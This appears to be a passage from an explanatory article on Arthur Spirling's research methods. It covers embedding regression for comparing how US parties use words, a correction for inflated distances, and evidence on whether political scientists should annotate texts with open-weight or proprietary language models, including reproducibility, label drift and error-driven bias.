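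Rodman's model also placed "hitler" near "german" in the period 1855–1879, before Hitler was born. It started training for the first period with vectors for the entire collection, so later events could affect the earliest results. The new method treats each period separately, but it borrows vectors from modern text. If a word near "equality" meant something different in 1855, the method will give it its modern meaning. The problem should be small for "slavery" and larger for words whose use has changed.

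### From vectors to a regression

To compare groups, Rodriguez and colleagues treat every use of a word as one observation. An ordinary regression explains a single number, such as income, by a person's characteristics. Theirs explains a whole vector:

**Y** = **XB** + **E**

**Y** has a row for each use of the word and a column for each number in its vector. **X** records the speaker's traits, such as party. **B** holds the coefficients the regression estimates, and **E** is what the traits do not explain.

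Suppose each vector has only two numbers. Democrats use "immigration" twice, with vectors (1, 2) and (3, 2), and Republicans use it twice, with vectors (4, 6) and (6, 6). If the only trait in **X** is being a Republican, the first row of **B** is the Democratic average, (2, 2). The second row is the Republican average minus the Democratic average, (5, 6) − (2, 2) = (3, 4).

Nobody could interpret a row of 300 numbers directly, so the researchers reduce it to its length. In this example, the length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. A longer coefficient means that the language around the word differs more between the parties. The length does not show how the language differs, so the researcher has to look at the words closest to each party's average.

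Some difference will appear by chance even if party does not matter. To allow for this, a program shuffles the party labels among the uses and recalculates the length. In the example, there are six ways to label two of the four uses "Republican." Two give a length of 5, two give 2 and two give 0. The real length is 5, and a third of the labelings give a length that great, so the p-value is 1/3. Four uses are far too few to conclude anything. With hundreds of uses, the program tries a large random selection of shuffles and reports the share that produce a coefficient at least as long as the real one. This test treats uses as independent. If one senator supplies half of them, the program should keep that senator's uses together when it shuffles, or the test will overstate the evidence.

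Rodriguez and colleagues applied the regression to speeches in Congress from 2009 to early 2017 and found that "immigration" was among the words the parties used most differently. They use "meaning" to refer only to the words that appear near a term, and make no claim about how those words affect anyone's understanding of it. Democrats and Republicans could define immigration identically and still produce a large coefficient if one party talked about visas and the other about the border, which would be a real political difference in emphasis. The researchers added that experts on the subject need to check any interpretation.

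Averaging also ignores word order, a problem that Spirling took care to avoid in his work on treaties. Models such as BERT, which also give each use of a word its own vector, take word order into account. *Achieving Semantic Consistency* (2024) presents evidence that BERT's vectors are more stable over time than those from models that researchers retrain on short periods. This evidence counts less against embedding regression than against the older practice, because embedding regression requires no retraining. Its main advantages over BERT are that it is faster and that a researcher can trace every vector to a dozen or so nearby words.

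### More languages, and a correction

The method requires both ready-made vectors and a matrix **A**, and for most languages researchers had neither in a convenient form. Rodriguez, Spirling, Stewart and Elisa Wirsching set out to supply them in *Multilanguage Word Embeddings for Social Scientists*, whose subtitle refers to resources for 157 languages. They trained vectors on Wikipedia using GloVe and fastText, another embedding method, and calculated the matching matrices. When they wrote the paper, the complete set covered 40 of the most common languages other than English, including a first or second language of most people in the world. Wikipedia is much smaller in some languages than in others, so the quality of the vectors probably varies too, and researchers working on less common languages have more reason to check them with native speakers.

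The other sequel corrects a fault in the original method. Breanna Green, Will Hobbs, Rodriguez, Spirling and Stewart studied why distances between group averages tend to be too large. Each average contains some random error. In an ordinary comparison of two numbers, errors can make the difference too high or too low, and they cancel out over many studies. A squared distance adds up squared errors, which are never negative, so they accumulate. On average,

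measured squared distance = true squared distance + noise

where the noise is the variance of each number divided by the number of uses, added up over all the numbers in both groups' vectors.

If two parties use a word in exactly the same way, the true distance between their average vectors is zero, but the distance estimated from a sample will usually be larger. When the vector for each use has 300 numbers, each with a variance of 1, and each party uses the word 50 times, the expected squared distance is 300 × (1/50 + 1/50) = 12. With 5,000 uses each, it is 0.12. Rare words will therefore look more divisive than common ones, and the parties will seem further apart in years when they mention a subject less often.

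The correction estimates the noise from how much the uses vary within each group, then subtracts it. In the four-use example above, the noise is 2, so the squared length falls from 25 to 23. According to the project's notes on CRAN, the main archive for R software, the researchers validated this kind of correction for squared distances and built it into conText, their program for embedding regression. They still maintain the program, and *Package 'conText'* (2026) dates the current version to May 2026.

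The shuffling test still works despite this problem, because shuffled groups are the same size as the real ones and so contain similar noise. *How Polarized are Online Conversations about Childhood?* (2024), an outside study that used a version of the method without the matrix **A**, relied on shuffling for this reason. The bias matters when researchers compare the lengths of coefficients, for example to rank words by how much they divide the parties. The finding that immigration was among the most divisive words depends on such a comparison. In the 2023 paper, Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledged the bias, but a ranking based on corrected distances would be more convincing.

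Throughout this work, Spirling and his coauthors expect a result to hold up when the analyst's arbitrary choices change, and they expect people to be able to recognize it as sensible. Researchers need both standards because a method can meet one and fail the other. For example, simple averages separated "Trump" from "trump" better than any of the alternatives, but the neighboring words were mostly "the" and "and," which only a person looking at them would have noticed.

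## Language models as research instruments and the case for open ones

In April 2023, three months before he moved to Princeton, Spirling published "Why open-source generative AI models are an ethical way forward for science" in *Nature*. He and his collaborators returned to the subject in later papers and talks.

Political scientists often use LLMs for annotation, which means assigning labels to texts for later analysis. A researcher who wants to know whether offensive posts spread further can have a model label 100,000 posts as offensive or not, and then run a regression on the labels. Another model might label the posts differently, so the choice of model becomes one more arbitrary decision, like the preprocessing choices Spirling studied earlier.

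Spirling uses the term "open-source" in his titles and slides. Strictly, a model is open-source if its code, training data and weights (the numbers it learned in training) are all public. The political scientists Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) name only one notable family of models with fully transparent training, OLMo from the research institute AI2, in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*. Most of the evidence concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download, store and run even if the developer keeps the training data secret. A proprietary model stays on its company's computers, and researchers usually send it texts over the internet.

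### A contest between human and machine arguments

Palmer and Spirling (2024) tested an LLM's ability to write political arguments. Alexis Palmer, then a doctoral student at NYU, also worked with Spirling on two papers about how researchers should use these models.

They collected arguments for and against positions in US politics from paid online workers and from an LLM. Human judges then compared the two kinds of argument and chose the stronger one, much as workers had compared State of the Union passages in Spirling's earlier study. Some judges, chosen at random, also learned whether a person or a machine had written each argument.

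Judges who did not know who had written each argument found the LLM's arguments at least as convincing as the human ones, but those who knew preferred the human ones. Palmer and Spirling suggested that voters may see such models as dangerous. They also warned politicians about the "liar's dividend," the advantage dishonest people gain when the public knows that fakes exist and starts to doubt genuine evidence.

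Palmer and Spirling called these "possibility" results. They selected the arguments that entered the contest, so the results show what an LLM can produce, not how good its typical argument is. Slightly more people in the treatment group than in the control group failed to complete the task properly, which could have made the groups a little less comparable.

### Repeating a study that used a company's model

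Two of Spirling's 2024 papers deal with LLMs as research instruments. The first, *Using proprietary language models in academic research requires explicit justification* (Palmer, Smith and Spirling, 2024), is a two-page comment in *Nature Computational Science* that places the burden of proof on researchers who choose a closed model. Ollion, Shen and colleagues (2024) weighed the merits and limits of such models in *The dangers of using proprietary LLMs for research*, published in another *Nature* journal. Spirling also discussed LLMs in public with the cognitive scientist Simon DeDeo at Princeton University's *LLM Forum* (2024).

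The second paper, by Christopher Barrie, Palmer and Spirling, is about replication. It starts from an old rule in political methodology, that other researchers should be able to get the reported results from the same data and code. With LLMs, they also need the same model. According to Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, Barrie, Palmer and Spirling ask two questions about any way of labeling texts:

| Way of labeling | Can others repeat it exactly? | Does it depend on one particular system? |
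|---|---|---|
| Running the original code | Yes | Yes, the same computing environment |
| Paying crowd workers | No | No |
| Using a proprietary LLM | No | Yes |

Nobody can recruit the same crowd workers again, but a new crowd should give similar answers on average. A proprietary model has neither advantage.

Barrie, Palmer and Spirling gave the same model the same labeling tasks over several months. The labels varied enough to affect the size and statistical significance of estimates based on them. James Bisbee, a political scientist at Vanderbilt University who later worked with Spirling, found similar changes in ChatGPT's answers. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), he, Clinton and colleagues asked ChatGPT to answer survey questions as different kinds of people. When they repeated a prompt from April 2023 in July, the distribution of answers had changed.

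Asking for a specific version of a model helps, but may not be enough to get consistent results. In *Evidence for Daily and Weekly Periodic Variability in GPT-4o Performance*, researchers gave one fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics question every three hours for about three months. Its average score rose and fell in a regular pattern that accounted for about 20 percent of the variance.

An outside researcher can't find the cause of such changes. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) point out that the company behind a commercial chatbot may add hidden instructions, filters or a web search to the language model, and can change any of them without notice. It can also withdraw the model. OpenAI withdrew two versions of GPT-3.5 that other researchers had compared in 2023, so nobody can now repeat that comparison.

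Open weights solve much of the reproducibility problem, because a researcher can keep a copy of the model and give it to anyone who wants to check her work. In tests by Barrie, Palmer and Spirling, the open-weight model Llama, which they ran on their own machines, varied less from run to run than the human coders did. The researcher should still record her hardware and software, which can also affect the output.

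The argument has spread to other fields. *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility* (McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues, 2026) asks psychologists to prioritize open models and to standardize how they report their use of LLMs.

The argument is that researchers should use open models by default, with exceptions. Michaelov and colleagues consider a closed model sufficient for an existence proof, where one success is enough to show that something is possible. Palmer and Spirling's contest was close to such a study. A closed model is much less suitable when a researcher wants to claim that it will behave the same way next year.

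Reproducing a result also doesn't make it right. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) used three leading models to rate how exposed different jobs are to LLMs. The average ratings differed by a factor of 3.6, and one estimate for US counties went from significantly negative to insignificantly positive depending on the model. If all three models had been open, other researchers could have reproduced each result, but the results would still have conflicted.

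### What wrong labels do to an estimate

Many researchers would accept the argument about replication and still choose a proprietary model because they expect it to make fewer mistakes. In *What To Do When Your LLM is Not State of the Art* (March 2025), Bisbee and Spirling examined how much a weaker model's extra mistakes matter. They considered studies whose explanatory variable is a model-assigned label with two values, such as offensive or not.

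Suppose there are 1,000 posts, half of them offensive. Offensive posts get 20 reposts on average and the others get 10, so the true difference is 10. A model mislabels a random 20 percent of each group:

| | Offensive posts | Other posts | Average reposts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled offensive | 400 | 100 | 18 |
| Labeled not offensive | 100 | 400 | 12 |

The estimated difference is 6, or 0.6 of the true difference. Each labeled group contains some posts that belong in the other, which pulls the two averages closer together. Statisticians call this attenuation. The factor of 0.6 is the share of offensive posts in the first row minus their share in the second, 0.8 − 0.2. Attenuation is worse when one class is rare. If only 250 of the 1,000 posts were offensive and the error rates stayed the same, the estimated difference would be about 4.9.

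If the researcher knows the error rates, she can undo the damage. Bisbee and Spirling use a method called bias-adjusted least squares, which Nguimkeu and colleagues published in 2021. It needs two numbers:

- the share of inoffensive posts that the model labels offensive, FP / (TN + FP)
- the share of offensive posts that it misses, FN / (FN + TP)

FP and FN are the counts of false positives and false negatives, and TN and TP are the counts of correct labels. In the balanced example, both rates are 0.2. With no other variables in the regression, the correction amounts to dividing the estimate by the attenuation factor, which gives 6 / 0.6 = 10, the true difference.

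The researcher has to estimate these rates from a "gold standard" sample, normally one that people have labeled carefully by hand. Errors in this sample carry over into the result. If the sample gave error rates of 25 percent instead of 20, the factor would be 0.5 and the corrected difference would be 12.

Bisbee and Spirling also allowed researchers to use the most advanced LLM available in place of people. This looks risky because LLMs tend to make the same mistakes. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera compared pairs of generative models and found that, of the texts at least one model mislabeled, both mislabeled an average of 52 percent in one dataset and 63 percent in another. Unrelated errors would have given about 13 and 12 percent. A model used to check another model's labels will therefore miss many of the errors.

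### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that mistakes are unrelated to the true label, the outcome and the other variables in the regression. Bisbee and Spirling found that this assumption was clearly violated in Rathje and colleagues' study of offensive social media posts, which had human labels for comparison. Three versions of GPT wrongly flagged about 15 percent of the inoffensive posts but missed 34 to 42 percent of the offensive ones. Bisbee and Spirling used these figures in a simulation and concluded that the correction might fail or inflate the estimate in such cases.

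Errors related to the outcome can be worse. In another of their examples, models guess US senators' parties from their tweets, and the outcome is the share of each senator's tweets that mention Covid-19. If a model tends to mistake Republicans who often tweet about the pandemic for Democrats, Republicans will seem to tweet about it less than they really do, and the gap between the parties can grow. Researchers can't detect this from the error rates alone, so they have to check which senators the model gets wrong.

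Bisbee and Spirling were still fairly optimistic. They compared 14 models on a task from Petter Törnberg's research, guessing politicians' parties from tweets in 11 countries, and found only small differences in error rates. They told their audience that "misclassification is rarely going to overturn conclusions" and that critics had overstated the accuracy argument against open-source models.

The evidence for the second claim is indirect, because every model named in their figures belongs to OpenAI. The comparison shows that researchers can often use an older or cheaper proprietary model without much loss. Whether they can also use an open model depends on how accurate open models are.

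### Open and commercial models compared

*Chatbots Are Not Reliable Text Annotators* (2023), an early test, found that open-source models came close to ChatGPT at recognizing political content, and that all the models did worse on a more esoteric concept. Hilbig (2026) ran a much broader comparison in *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs*, testing five open-weight models on a laptop against four commercial ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 34 labeling tasks from political science.

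Hilbig scored the models mainly by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both false alarms and missed cases. The best commercial model beat the best local one by an average of only 0.015, and a local model matched or won on 9 tasks. The gap depended on the kind of task:

| Complexity of task | Best local model | Best commercial model |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.735 | 0.740 |
| High | 0.555 | 0.605 |

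The comparison slightly favors local models, which had five chances at the best score on each task, while commercial models had four. It still provides most of what the 2025 talk lacked. For simple labeling tasks, accuracy is now a weak reason to choose a proprietary model.

The talk's other claim, that errors rarely overturn conclusions, has less support. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 annotation tasks from published studies with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Labels from leading models produced the wrong conclusion for about 31 percent of the hypotheses, and labels from small models did so for about half.

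The disagreement is partly about what counts as overturning a conclusion. Baumann and colleagues count a conclusion as wrong if, for example, a real effect is no longer statistically significant, and such missed effects were the most common error. Attenuation would produce many of them, because an estimate that shrinks from 10 to 6 may no longer be significant. Bisbee and Spirling might reasonably call that damage moderate, since the estimate still has the right sign. Error rates approached 70 percent for results close to the usual significance threshold.

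However, attenuation cannot explain results that change sign. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera used LLMs to label tweets by members of Congress as civil or uncivil, then estimated whether Republicans were less civil than Democrats. With human labels, the coefficient for Republicans was negative, meaning that their tweets were less often uncivil. With LLM labels, it was positive for all ten combinations of model and prompt, and significantly so for eight. Some of the models were open and others proprietary, so using an open model did not prevent the reversal.

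In this study the label was the outcome, whereas Bisbee and Spirling had considered labels as explanatory variables. The problem is still the one they identified, because at least one model's errors were concentrated on the party variable. Their optimism is justified when errors are close to random, but the newer studies suggest that researchers should not assume they are.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera corrected the sign with a different method, design-based supervised learning, which combines the model's labels with a random sample of human ones. It does not require the model's errors to be random, but it can leave a lot of uncertainty. When they used human labels for 10 percent of the tweets, the confidence interval had these widths:

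| Labels used | Width of interval |
|---|---|
| Human sample alone | 0.25 |
| Human sample and best LLM setup | 0.30 |
| Human sample and worst LLM setup | 0.46 |

Adding either LLM's labels made the estimate less precise. Combining three open-weight models gave a more precise estimate than either LLM did, but only about as precise as the human sample alone. This supports Bisbee and Spirling's advice to collect a hand-checked sample, and it raises the question of whether a project needs the LLM.

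The gap between leading and small models in Baumann and colleagues' results is also a problem for anyone who wants to run a model on a laptop. But some open-weight models are very large, and a researcher who can use a university's computers or rent some does not have to choose a small one.

### Reasons to use a proprietary model

A defender of proprietary models could reply that human coders are inconsistent too. Two teams with the same instructions will label some texts differently, yet political scientists have relied on human coders for decades. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera add that Barrie, Palmer and Spirling compared several models with a single pool of crowd workers, which made the humans look more consistent. This weakens the claim that LLMs in general are less stable than people, but it does little to defend proprietary models, because the only model that varied less than the humans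 was Llama, which was installed locally.

Researchers can also publish the labels that a proprietary model produced, so that anyone can rerun the regression. This is worth doing, but it lets others check only the last step. Once the company withdraws the model, other researchers cannot apply it to new texts or test whether a slightly different instruction would have changed the result.

Convenience is a better reason to use a commercial model, because a researcher doesn't have to install anything. Hilbig paid only about $4 for 16,425 labels from the cheapest OpenAI model in the test, though the same number from GPT-5.5 would have cost about $71. The local models had no such charges and took 5 to 29 minutes to label a typical set of 500 texts. The texts also stayed on his own machine, which matters for confidential records that a researcher may not be allowed to send to a company.

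Sometimes the proprietary model is the subject of the research. Anyone who studies how ChatGPT answers voters' questions has to use ChatGPT rather than an open model. The findings apply to the product at the time of the test, so the researcher should report the date and version.

The strongest reason to use a proprietary model is accuracy on difficult tasks, where Hilbig found a gap of about 0.05 between proprietary and open models. These tasks have many categories or several labels per text, and a researcher coding the detailed content of treaties or party manifestos may well face one. She can check which kind of model is more accurate on her task by testing both on 100 to 300 hand-labeled texts, as Hilbig recommends. If the proprietary model is clearly better, she has the explicit justification that Palmer and colleagues ask for.
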